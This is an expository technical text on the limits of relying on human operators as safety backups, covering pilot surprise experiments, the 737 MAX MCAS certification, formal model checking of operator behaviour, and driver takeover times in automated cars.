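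Casner and colleagues tested whether pilots could apply their training when an emergency came without the usual cues. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from the regular training program: a stall, wind shear and an engine failure during takeoff. Each pilot faced them both as practiced in training and in a less predictable form. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely. The pilots had practiced all three emergencies, so lack of training in the individual maneuvers does not explain the difference. Regular training had given them a lot of practice in responding but little in recognizing when to respond.

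Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested surprise more directly in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty airline pilots each recovered from an expected and an unexpected stall in a simulator. They had more difficulty following the steps of the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had two groups of ten pilots practice handling control problems. One group knew what was coming, while the other had unpredictable and varied exercises. The second group did better in a later test with a surprising problem.

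These samples are too small to estimate how often crews would fail in service, and a pilot in a simulator always has some reason to expect trouble. But they are good evidence that testing pilots under announced conditions gives results that are too optimistic. Drivers show a related first-failure effect. The experiments also make Boeing's simulator result less reassuring, because a stall is a familiar emergency that pilots practice for, while neither Lion Air crew had been told that MCAS existed.

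### The case for relying on trained crews

Manufacturers can reasonably reply that pilots are selected, trained and regularly tested, and that airliners have become extremely safe under a certification system that gives credit for pilots' responses to failures. In its covering letter, the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and counted one US airline passenger death in more than ten years. A rule that gave no such credit would force manufacturers to automate responses to many failures that crews handle well, and the added automation would have faults of its own, as MCAS did. The results from Casner and colleagues partly support this view, because pilots responded consistently and appropriately when an emergency looked like the one they had practiced.

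The NTSB also objected to treating the crew's actions as irrelevant to the Ethiopian crash. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) named only MCAS activation as the probable cause. The NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered the airplane by managing the event properly with the available procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months before the crash. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, lists inappropriate crew actions alongside MCAS in its summary of the accident.

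The NTSB is probably right that recovery was possible, and the first Lion Air crew recovered without knowing about MCAS. But a certification argument requires an estimate of how often crews will recover. Aviation Week notes that after the first crash, regulators required airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions, but not formal training.

A rough calculation shows how reliable the crews had to be. Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations during or shortly after takeoff, mostly from faulty angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. That is about one per 10 million hours, a lower rate than the MAX's own short record suggests. Suppose that each such fault triggered MCAS and that a crew's failure to respond would destroy the airplane. To keep the harm rate *h* = *d* × *p* within the catastrophic limit of one per billion hours, *p* could be at most

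(1 in 1 billion) ÷ (1 in 10 million) = 1 in 100.

Crews lost the airplane on two of the three known flights. If *p* had been 1 in 100, the chance of two or more losses in three flights would have been about 3 in 10,000. The three flights are not a random sample, since two involved the same faulty sensor and investigators may never hear of a crew that recovers. But even if another hundred crews had recovered without investigators hearing of it, the failure rate would have been about 2 percent, and the fleet had flown far too few hours for that many sensor faults to be likely.

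The good record of earlier 737s was also weaker evidence than it seemed. A bad sensor could give their crews a false stick shaker and misleading airspeed, but those airplanes had no MCAS to push the nose down as well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that adding MCAS invalidated the old assumptions about how crews would respond to a bad sensor in certain conditions. Boeing had carried those assumptions over from previous models without formally validating them again. MCAS had changed the probability *p* that the safety assessment took from the earlier airplanes.

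### Changes after the crashes

Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, responds only once to an erroneous reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract with the column. The first change makes it much less likely that the crew will have to intervene, and the others make intervening easier. Boeing also revised the manuals and pilot training.

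Changing the certification process took longer. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers assess every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. It also asked for displays that direct crews to the most urgent action, citing the 2009 crash of Air France 447, whose crew faced a succession of messages that did not make the cause clear. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

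In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require safety assessments that consider effects on the whole airplane and realistic pilot response times. In August 2024, the FAA adopted a new rule on system safety assessments that brought its requirements closer to those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. An advisory group had recommended such a revision more than twenty years earlier, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had criticized the delay.

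The US and European approaches still allow credit for pilot action. Under European guidance, this credit should agree with service experience and acceptable human factors evaluations, and the crew must be able to act in the time available without exceptional skill or strength. This is a better basis than a standard 4-second response time, but it depends on the manufacturer choosing a realistic test. Boeing could cite simulator evaluations for MCAS, but they left out the stick shaker.

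Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed that, for every major hazard whose mitigation relies mainly on pilot action, the FAA ask whether the hazard could be catastrophic given everything else happening in the cockpit. If it could, the FAA should consider whether the design needs further protection. This check does not require predicting how quickly a pilot will respond. Applying it to MCAS would have drawn attention to the system's reliance on a single sensor before any pilot had to compensate for it.

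## Model checking with formal models of the operator

ISO 26262 represents the driver with a rating, and Boeing's assessment of MCAS relied on a response time. Engineers can instead write an operator model, a formal description of what the human does, and analyze it together with a model of the machine. The usual technique is model checking, in which a program checks whether any situation the combined model can reach breaks a stated rule. Model checking is good at finding dangerous sequences of ordinary actions, which a test with 20 drivers could easily miss.

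### A takeover in eight states

A model checker works with states and transitions. A state assigns a value to every variable in the model. A transition is a permitted step from one state to another.

Suppose a car has three automation modes. In automated mode, the car steers and controls its speed. In speed-only mode, it holds a set speed while the driver steers. In manual mode, the driver does both. The car has just issued a takeover request, and the driver has learned a four-step task:

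1. Look at the road.
2. Turn the steering wheel. A firm turn switches the car to manual mode, but a light turn switches it only to speed-only mode.
3. Check the mode display, and press the off button if it shows anything except manual.
4. Start driving with the wheel and pedals, as in an ordinary car.

The model has two variables, the mode and the number of steps the driver has passed, so it has 3 × 5 = 15 conceivable states. The engineers cannot know how firmly a driver will turn the wheel, so they include a transition for each kind of turn.

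They also need a property to check. Here it is that the driver never reaches the end of the task while the car is in any mode except manual. Engineers write such properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system changes over time:

G ¬(steps = 4 ∧ mode ≠ manual)

G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

The model checker starts from the state in which the car is in automated mode and no steps have passed, then follows every transition until it finds no new states. It reaches six states. After the second step the car may be in manual or speed-only mode, but the third step always leaves it in manual mode, so the property holds.

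Now suppose the engineers allow the driver to skip step 3. The checker reaches two more states, and one of them breaks the property. It then prints a counterexample, the path that led there:

| Event | Mode | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| Car requests a takeover | Automated | 0 |
| Driver looks at the road | Automated | 1 |
| Driver turns the wheel lightly | Speed-only | 2 |
| Driver skips the mode check | Speed-only | 3 |
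| Driver starts driving | Speed-only | 4 |

If this driver comes up behind a slow truck, they may expect the car to slow down because their foot is off the accelerator, but the car will hold its speed.

The engineers could train drivers to check the display, but then the proof would again depend on the step that drivers skip. They could also change the car so that any turn of the wheel selects manual mode. The checker would then reach only five states, and the property would hold whether or not the driver checked the display. But an accidental nudge of the wheel would turn off all the automation, so the engineers would need another property to cover that case.

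### Finding mode confusion

The counterexample shows mode confusion, because the driver believes the car is in manual mode. TNO's researchers used diagrams and test drives to look for this problem in a BMW. Rushby showed how to automate part of the search in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002). He wrote down the operator's mental model, or understanding of how the machine behaves, as a second set of states and transitions. A model checker then ran it alongside the model of the machine and looked for any sequence of events after which the two did not match.

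His example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed a "capture" function that would level the airplane off there. Shortly after the airplane passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began the leveling-off maneuver and, as designed, disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This put the autopilot back into a climbing mode, now with no altitude limit. The only warning that the function was off was a label disappearing from a display. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet, and the airplane leveled off at about 5,500.

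Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, one for which of four modes controlled the climb and one for whether the capture function was on. A third variable recorded whether the pilot believed that the airplane would level off. In the pilot's mental model, the capture function stays on until the airplane reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot turns it off. The checker tested whether the pilot always expects the airplane to level off when the autopilot is set to do so, and only then. It took 0.24 seconds to find the sequence that had surprised the captain.

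Leveson and Palmer had earlier found the same problem by examining a formal description by hand, and had suggested a repair. When Rushby applied the repair and reran the checker, it found a new disagreement. If the pilot set the autopilot to hold the current altitude, the repaired system turned the capture function off, but the pilot would expect it to stay on. Fixing that revealed another problem, which occurred when the pilot pressed the capture button a second time during the leveling-off maneuver. After one more change, the checker found no errors in any of the seven reachable states. Each run took a fraction of a second, so designers could use the method to test changes before building anything.

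He also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any moment, and the checker found many errors. He then added a light showing whether the capture function was on. When he assumed that the pilot looked at the light before every action, the pilot always predicted the result correctly. The proof therefore depends on the pilot reading the light, just as the takeover proof depends on the driver reading the mode display.

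Nobody can directly observe a pilot's mental model, but Rushby argues that a plausible model, such as one taken from the training manual, is enough to find designs that invite errors. He wants to combine this method with simulator trials, which are more realistic because they use real pilots but can cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences. This is a good defense of the counterexamples, because engineers can replay one on the real system and see whether it happens. It is a weaker defense of a result with no errors, since real pilots may hold beliefs that the model leaves out.

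In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) applied model checking to a system with a driver, looking for ambiguities in its specification that could confuse the driver. They found 23 transitions for which the specification did not determine what the system would do. Another check found 52 transitions that broke at least one rule about how the interface should show the driver what the system is doing.

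### Modeling the operator's task

The pilot in Rushby's model can press any button at any time. A task model is narrower because it describes only what a trained person does to reach a goal. Human factors engineers already write such models when they design procedures and training. *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) describes both a language for writing task models, called the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), and a program that converts them into input for a model checker.

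In EOFM, each goal is an activity. The analyst divides it into smaller activities and finally into actions, such as pressing a button. An activity can have a precondition, which must be true before it starts; a repeat condition, under which the person does it again; and a completion condition, which is true when it is finished. The analyst also specifies whether the parts happen in a fixed order, in any order or at the same time, and whether the person does all of them or only some. In the takeover example, "take over" would be an activity with a takeover request as its precondition and manual mode as its completion condition. "Switch off remaining automation" would be a smaller activity inside it, with the precondition that the display does not show manual.

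Every activity and action is in one of three states: ready, executing or done. An activity that is part of a larger one can start only while the larger one is executing, and only if its own precondition is true. These rules define the task model's states and transitions, which a program translates into the language of the Symbolic Analysis Laboratory, a set of model checkers. Analysts then combine this model of the operator with separate models of the operator's goals, the controls and displays, the automation and the surroundings.

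Bolton and colleagues tested the method on a driver who uses cruise control while approaching a traffic light. The property was that the car never enters the intersection while the light is red. The modeled driver makes no mistakes, but the checker still found a way to run the light:

1. The driver reaches the desired speed, switches on cruise control and takes their foot off the accelerator.
2. Another car tries to merge, so the driver accelerates to let it in behind.
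3. The light turns yellow, and the driver releases the accelerator to roll to a stop.
4. The driver feels the car slow down and expects it to keep slowing.
5. Cruise control holds the car at the speed set earlier, and the car goes through the red light.

The property held after the researchers added a cruise control light to the dashboard and had the modeled driver check it before rolling to a stop.

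In this model, drivers always have access to everything the car displays. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that the language ignores the limits of attention and memory. They also note that the checker found the problem only because the modeled driver did not remember switching on cruise control. Giving the driver a perfect memory would have made the model more detailed, but the checker would have missed the fault. An operator model therefore has to include the relevant weaknesses, which analysts have to know or guess.

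### Adding human error

Analysts who write errors into a task model by hand tend to include only the ones they already suspect. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) avoids this by replacing every action in the task with a set of alternatives. The person can perform the action correctly, omit it, repeat it or perform another available action. Combinations of these produce steps in the wrong order. The analyst limits the total number of errors, because otherwise the model would allow any sequence of available actions.

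A second method starts from lapses of attention. Bolton and Bass, in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, let the modeled person ignore the conditions on an activity. The person may then skip the whole activity, repeat it or start it at the wrong time. For example, the takeover driver might not notice that the display shows speed-only mode, and so not press the off button.

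They applied this method to a pump that gives hospital patients pain medication on request. A practitioner enters the dose, the minimum delay between doses and the hourly limit. They checked whether the pump delivers medication only when all three values match the prescription.

| Design | Slips allowed | States visited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4,072,083 | Property holds |
| Original | 1 | 1,591,373 | Counterexample |
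| Pump will not start until the practitioner reviews the values | 1 | 43,033,617 | Property holds |
| Hospital procedure requires a review | 1 | 44,532,648 | Property holds |
| Pump will not start until the practitioner reviews the values | 2 | 85,868,280 | Counterexample |
| Hospital procedure requires a review | 2 | 5,478,564 | Counterexample |

In the first counterexample, the practitioner sets the dose, forgets to change the delay and presses "enter", which accepts the wrong value. A compulsory review catches this. With two slips, however, the practitioner can overlook the delay once when entering the values and again when reviewing them. If only the hospital's procedure requires the review, the practitioner can skip it. (For the last two rows, the researchers first removed one error they thought unrealistic, in which the practitioner mistakes one screen for another.)

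In a similar study of a radiation therapy machine, Bolton and colleagues found that if the operator pressed the wrong key and then corrected the mistake, the machine could fire a beam at X-ray power without the beam spreader in place. They changed the model so that the beam was not ready until it had reached the correct power. After that change, the unsafe firing could not occur in the model with up to four errors. This repair works because the machine blocks the dangerous action, while both pump repairs add another human check that can fail in the same way as the first.

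Two slips may also be more likely than they sound, because a practitioner who misses the delay after an interruption may still be distracted during the review.

These methods also have a practical limit, because the number of states can grow so fast that a computer runs out of memory. To keep the pump model manageable, Bolton and Bass recorded each value only as correct or incorrect. In the 2012 method, the number of states grows exponentially with the error limit, but only linearly when the analysts model lapses of attention.

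Time is a more serious problem for the fallback assumption. The 2012 method leaves out actions that come too early or too late, because its models do not represent time explicitly. Model checkers can handle clocks, but Bolton and colleagues wrote in 2011 that only very simple models with clocks could be fully verified. An analysis without clocks can show that a driver who follows the four steps ends up in manual mode, but not that the driver gets there within the time budget.

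### Probabilistic operator models

The methods so far show whether a dangerous sequence is possible. In probabilistic model checking, analysts attach a probability to each transition, and the program calculates how likely the system is to reach a dangerous state. Suppose that 1 driver in 10 turns the wheel lightly and 1 in 20 skips the mode check. If the two are unrelated, the probability that a takeover ends in the wrong mode is

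0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005,

or 1 in 200. For a model that is too large to search completely, statistical model checking runs through a random sample of sequences and gives an estimate with a confidence interval.

*A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) adds probabilities of human error to EOFM. It takes them from CREAM, an established method for predicting human error. Experts first rate nine working conditions, including the time available, the time of day and the person's experience, by whether each helps or harms performance. The analyst then decides what kind of mental work a task involves and how that work is most likely to fail. For the mode check, the work would be observation and the failure would be "observation not made". Each type of failure has a standard probability, derived from a large database of human performance,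 which the analyst adjusts using the experts' ratings.

This is a reasonable way to decide which errors to fix first, but the probabilities don't come from measuring the people who will use the new system. Bolton and colleagues note that other researchers revised CREAM because they found large error ranges and inconsistencies between its versions. The rating for experience also fits automation poorly. Experts would probably rate a year of experience as helpful, but a driver who has seen the correct mode on the display for a year may have stopped looking at it.

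A probabilistic model can also help engineers design a system that responds to the driver's state. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes work in progress on a system that monitors the state of the car and the driver's eye movements, heart rate and other signs. A neural network estimates how attentive the driver is. A controller then decides whether to alert the driver with a sound, an image or a vibration, and whether to change the car's speed. The researchers generate this controller with probabilistic model checking, so the tool searches for decisions that meet the requirements rather than checking decisions an engineer has already made.

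An invented two-state model shows how such a tool can compare decisions. In every 10 seconds, an attentive driver becomes inattentive with probability 0.05, and an inattentive driver becomes attentive again with probability *r*. If *x* is the long-run share of time that the driver is inattentive, changes in the two directions must balance:

0.05 × (1 − *x*) = *r* × *x*, so *x* = 0.05 / (0.05 + *r*).

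Suppose *r* is 0.2 without an alert, which leaves the driver inattentive 20 percent of the time. If an alert raises *r* to 0.8, that share falls to about 6 percent. A requirement of at most 10 percent inattention would therefore rule out a controller that never alerts the driver.

The calculation depends on an accurate value of *r*, which engineers would have to measure by alerting inattentive drivers and counting how many look up. The real system must also estimate attention correctly. If it mistakes a daydreaming driver for an attentive one, a formally verified controller can make a decision suited to an attentive driver.

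### Changes in behavior after deployment

All of these models produce the same results for the first day of use and the three-hundredth, unless the analysts include changes in the operator's behavior. How much this matters depends on the type of model. If the takeover model allows drivers to skip the mode check, a proof already covers a driver who skips it every time. The proof fails only if drivers start doing something the model does not allow, such as pressing the accelerator instead of turning the wheel.

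Probabilities are more fragile, because they can become wrong even if drivers do nothing new. If drivers skip the check in 1 takeover in 20 during testing but in half of takeovers a year later, the share that end in the wrong mode rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. Improving the car could encourage drivers to skip the check. If engineers make light turns of the wheel less likely to cause a problem, the display will show manual more often and drivers will have less reason to check it.

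Analysts can represent such changes in model checking. Bolton and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Basuki and others that included habituation, impatience and carefulness in a formal model of the user. For the takeover driver, analysts could add a variable that counts how many times in a row the display has already shown manual when the driver looked. They might assume that the driver always checks at first but may skip the check once the count reaches 20. The checker would then find a longer counterexample that a test of ten takeovers would miss, in which 20 uneventful takeovers come before the light turn and the skipped check.

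Model checking cannot establish whether 20 is the right number. Some drivers might stop checking after five takeovers, and others might never stop. To find out, researchers have to observe people using the system for long enough to form habits.

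## How long drivers take to resume control

An operator model can list the steps of a takeover, but researchers have to measure how long they take, mostly in driving simulators. In a typical experiment, the participant plays a game while the simulated car drives itself along a motorway. The car issues a takeover request because crashed vehicles block the lane ahead. The simulator records the takeover time, from the request to the participant's first control input. The time budget, from the request until the car would reach the crashed vehicles, is often 7 seconds.

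### The steps of a takeover

A driver who is reading a phone has to do roughly six things:

1. Notice the request.
2. Look up at the road.
3. Put the phone down and move their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals.
4. Understand the scene, including any cars behind and alongside.
5. Choose whether to brake, steer or do both.
6. Carry out the maneuver and stabilize the car.

The steps in resuming control overlap, because people can look around while they reach for the wheel. Moving the arms can take longer than perceiving the request and thinking about it.

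Many researchers measure takeover time from the request until the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. Others measure until the driver presses a button. A driver can do any of these before understanding the scene. Suppose a car traveling at 100 km/h issues a request 7 seconds before it would hit a wreck, and the driver first turns the wheel after 2.7 seconds. By then the car has covered 75 of the 194 meters to the wreck, and the driver may not yet have checked whether the next lane is free.

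Recordings from real traffic show that danger can keep growing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied Level 2 cars, whose drivers supervise the system and often intervene without a request. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if both vehicles kept their speed, reached its lowest value in the five seconds after the assistance switched off rather than the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

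Some of this is unavoidable, because drivers intervene when a gap is closing and brakes take time to work. Even so, a safety argument cannot assume that the hazard ends at disengagement.

### Average takeover times

The largest synthesis of the experiments is a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants, and only five of the studies used a real car. Across different conditions, the studies yielded 520 mean takeover times, which averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

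The range is so wide partly because the tasks had little in common. In one experiment, people only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. The 19.79-second mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same study, so that most other things stayed equal:

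| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without a task | +1.19 s* |
| Surrounding traffic | +0.49 s* |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s* |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
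| Sound instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s* |
| Vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s* |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers also responded faster once they had experienced a takeover, so experiments that repeat the takeover request underestimate how long drivers take the first time.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model to all 520 means. For an urgent takeover at Level 3, with an audible request, a visual task and empty hands, the model predicts 2.15 seconds. A handheld device adds 0.56 seconds, for a prediction of 2.71 seconds. That increase is less than half the figure from the paired comparisons, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Low urgency has the largest effect in the model, raising the prediction to 3.43 seconds.

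Age had no consistent effect, although some studies compared people in their twenties with people around seventy. Older drivers may react more slowly but compensate by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in other tasks.

### Ability and motivation

Drivers take longer to resume control when they are given more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from Summala's research on braking. Ability determines how fast a driver could intervene, while motivation determines how fast the driver chooses to. Someone with half a minute to spare can check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the wheel. Participants given a 60-second countdown therefore did not necessarily need the 20 seconds they took.

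A longer budget can still help, because drivers usually don't use up all the extra time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. One of the experiments they list tested four budgets:

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left after the first input |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
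| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

When the time budget rose from 3 to 7 seconds, drivers used less than a quarter of the extra time before acting, which left the rest for steering around the hazard.

The distinction also makes it risky to apply a takeover time measured on one system to another. If drivers take over in 2 seconds in an emergency, a manufacturer cannot assume they will respond as quickly to a calm message that the motorway section is ending. An unhurried 15-second response to such a message does not prove that the driver would have failed in an emergency.

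### Why the mean cannot justify a time budget

A safety argument requires an estimate of how many drivers will take longer than the time budget, which the mean takeover time does not provide. According to the 2026 review, takeover times are typically right-skewed. Most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer, while response times cannot fall below zero.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the takeover time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose the mean is 2.7 seconds and the standard deviation, which measures how much drivers differ, is 1.5 seconds. The bell curve for the logarithm then has variance

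σ² = ln(1 + (1.5/2.7)²) = 0.269, so σ = 0.519,

and its center is

μ = ln 2.7 − σ²/2 = 0.859.

For a 7-second budget, the limit lies

(ln 7 − 0.859) / 0.519 = 2.10

standard deviations above the center, and about 1.8 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. For 10 seconds, the figure is 0.27 percent, or about 1 driver in 370.

These inputs are illustrative. The 520 means also have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but it measures variation between experimental conditions, not between drivers. In the experiments tabulated in Liang and colleagues' review, the standard deviations between drivers range from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds, so 1.5 seconds is plausible but toward the high end.

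The estimated share of drivers who take longer than 10 seconds also depends on the shape of the curve. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 1 driver in 1.8 million beyond 10 seconds. Twenty participants, a common sample size in this field, are too few to distinguish the two curves in that range. By the method used for controllability tests, showing with 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.27 percent of drivers exceed 10 seconds would require testing about 1,100 drivers, all of whom respond within 10 seconds.

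Conditions that slow the average driver also tend to spread drivers out. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation. To see what this does to the tail, add their 1.33 seconds for a handheld device to the example and let the standard deviation grow in proportion, to 2.24 seconds:

| Time budget | Drivers who take longer, original example | Drivers who take longer, with handheld device |
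|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | 40% | 70% |
| 5 s | 7.4% | 25% |
| 7 s | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| 10 s | 0.27% | 2.2% |

Mean takeover time rises by about half, but the share of drivers who miss a 10-second limit rises eightfold. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks when an urgent takeover is possible. That seems sensible even if the true effect is closer to the model's estimate of 0.56 seconds.

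Real takeover times may have a heavier tail than a lognormal curve. If 1 driver in 100 is asleep and does not respond within 10 seconds, and the rest follow the original example, the share who miss the limit rises from 0.27 percent to about 1.3 percent. About four in five of those failures come from sleeping drivers. An experiment with 30 drivers from this population would have a 74 percent chance of including no sleeping drivers, and an experiment that recruits alert volunteers would almost never include any.

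Published mean takeover times can omit drivers who failed to take over. In some experiments, a few drivers never reacted before the simulated collision, and the researchers left them out of the mean because they had no takeover time to record. If 19 drivers average 2.7 seconds and the twentieth crashes without reacting, the reported mean is still 2.7 seconds, although 5 percent of participants failed to take over.

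Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme takeover times, beyond even the 99.999th percentile, and that one cannot tell from their results which time budget is safe. They ask researchers to publish every individual takeover time, which would at least make the middle of the distribution much clearer.

### Takeovers in real cars

Drivers may behave differently when a crash could hurt them. The evidence closest to everyday Level 3 driving comes from Wizard-of-Oz experiments, in which a hidden or rear-seat driver controls the car in place of the automation. *Wizard-of-Oz studies on test track and public roads* (Pipkorn, 2021) describes such experiments for L3Pilot, a European research project.

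One test-track experiment produced fairly reassuring results. In *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 Volvo employees followed another car at up to 70 km/h and played a game on a tablet while their own car appeared to drive itself. After 4.5 or 14 minutes, they received a takeover request about 9 to 11 seconds before a narrow path between traffic cones. All switched off the automation well before the cones, and nobody crashed. They began steering no later than when they drove the whole way themselves, though their speed and acceleration were slightly higher. Simulator studies had found larger declines in driving performance after automation.

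The researchers could not tell whether the real car or the generous timing explained the difference. The participants had also practiced the takeover and the cone course, and even the longer automated stretch lasted only 14 minutes.

In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023), 30 people each received four requests to take over on public roads, after 5 or 6 minutes of automated driving. They were free to do something else while the car drove itself. At 38 percent of the requests, they were already looking at the road ahead.

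Pipkorn's public-road research also found that a takeover request can make drivers look at the dashboard instead of the road. According to Chalmers, the Swedish university where she did this work, drivers took 15 seconds to return to paying roughly as much attention to the road ahead as in manual driving. She concludes that the automation should remain responsible for safety until it switches off, and preferably for some time afterwards. On this view, a 10-second limit, which is also the figure in UN Regulation 157 for Level 3 systems, can expire while the driver is still working out what the surrounding traffic is doing.

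Carmakers report shorter takeover times. The 2026 review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Most of these people were probably test drivers, whose job includes watching for trouble. If so, their times are better evidence of how quickly attentive supervisors take over than of how quickly fallback-ready users do when they are reading.

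### Takeover quality

A driver who responds in one second by wrenching the wheel has a short takeover time but may hit the car alongside. Researchers therefore also measure takeover quality, using the smallest time to collision, the hardest braking and how well the car keeps its lane. According to a summary by NRSO, a Greek road safety observatory, a meta-analysis of 51 studies by Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with stronger acceleration and more variation in lane position. Urgent situations call for both a fast response and a hard maneuver, so this association doesn't show that responding quickly causes bad driving.

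The speed and quality of a takeover may also depend on different factors. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analyzed 466 simulator takeovers by 57 drivers. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, but takeover quality depended more on spare capacity, which is how far a driver's ability exceeds the demands of the task. A louder warning could therefore shorten the takeover time without making a difficult lane change easier.

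No single measure captures takeover quality. For example, a driver can achieve a large minimum time to collision, a sign of safety, by braking so hard that the car behind has trouble stopping. The 2026 review found 38 indicators in the literature and no agreed standard, which makes it hard to say what share of takeovers succeed.

### Silent failures

All these times start from a takeover request or a visible event. After a silent failure, the driver first has to notice the failure, and if the driver never does, there is no takeover time to measure.

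*The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two simulator experiments with 24 and 27 drivers. Drivers responded quickly to a stop sign, a pedestrian stepping out or a braking car, but they often failed to react when the automation quit at low speed. In one version, the car slowed to 11 km/h as it approached a red light, then its automation switched off 12 to 20 meters before the junction. At that speed, the driver had about 4 to 6.5 seconds to stop. That would be enough time for a driver who knew about the failure, but a car already slowing for a red light appears to be working.

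These drivers had to intervene about once every 3 minutes, so they had good reason to expect problems. The researchers cite an earlier simulator study in which the automation failed just before a curve while participants were using a display in the car, and every participant left the road.

For silent failures, a safety argument therefore has to count the drivers who never notice, as well as timing those who do.

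### Adaptive time budgets

Because takeover times vary so much, some researchers want the car to adjust the time budget to the driver and the traffic. In their review, Liang and colleagues propose the rule

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The buffer is the time left for braking or changing lanes after the driver's first conscious input. Subtracting takeover times from the time budgets that earlier studies had recommended gives an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. More than two thirds of the recommended time therefore came after most experiments stop timing.

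Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to find the best buffer. In a simulator, 57 drivers travelling at 100 km/h faced a blocked lane, always with 7 seconds' notice. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. Drivers drove best and were most satisfied when the buffer was 5 to 6 seconds, and they generally wanted more than 7 seconds' notice.

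The experiment provides limited evidence for a 5-second buffer. Every driver had the same 7 seconds, so only those who responded within 2 seconds had a 5-second buffer. These drivers may have been quicker in general or faced easier scenes. To find out whether extra time causes better driving, researchers would have to vary the time budget.

The experiment's adaptive rule sets a driver's time budget by adding 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds therefore gets 9.35 seconds, while one at 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. The researchers report that the rule matched drivers' preferences better than a fixed 7 seconds, with 13 percent less average error. But because most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, a longer fixed budget might also have matched their preferences better. No driver has yet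 tried the rule, and the researchers call it a first step.

Any such rule can also fail for the few drivers who take much longer than the rest. If the car predicts that a driver who has fallen asleep will resume control in 2.5 seconds, a buffer of 6 seconds will not be enough.

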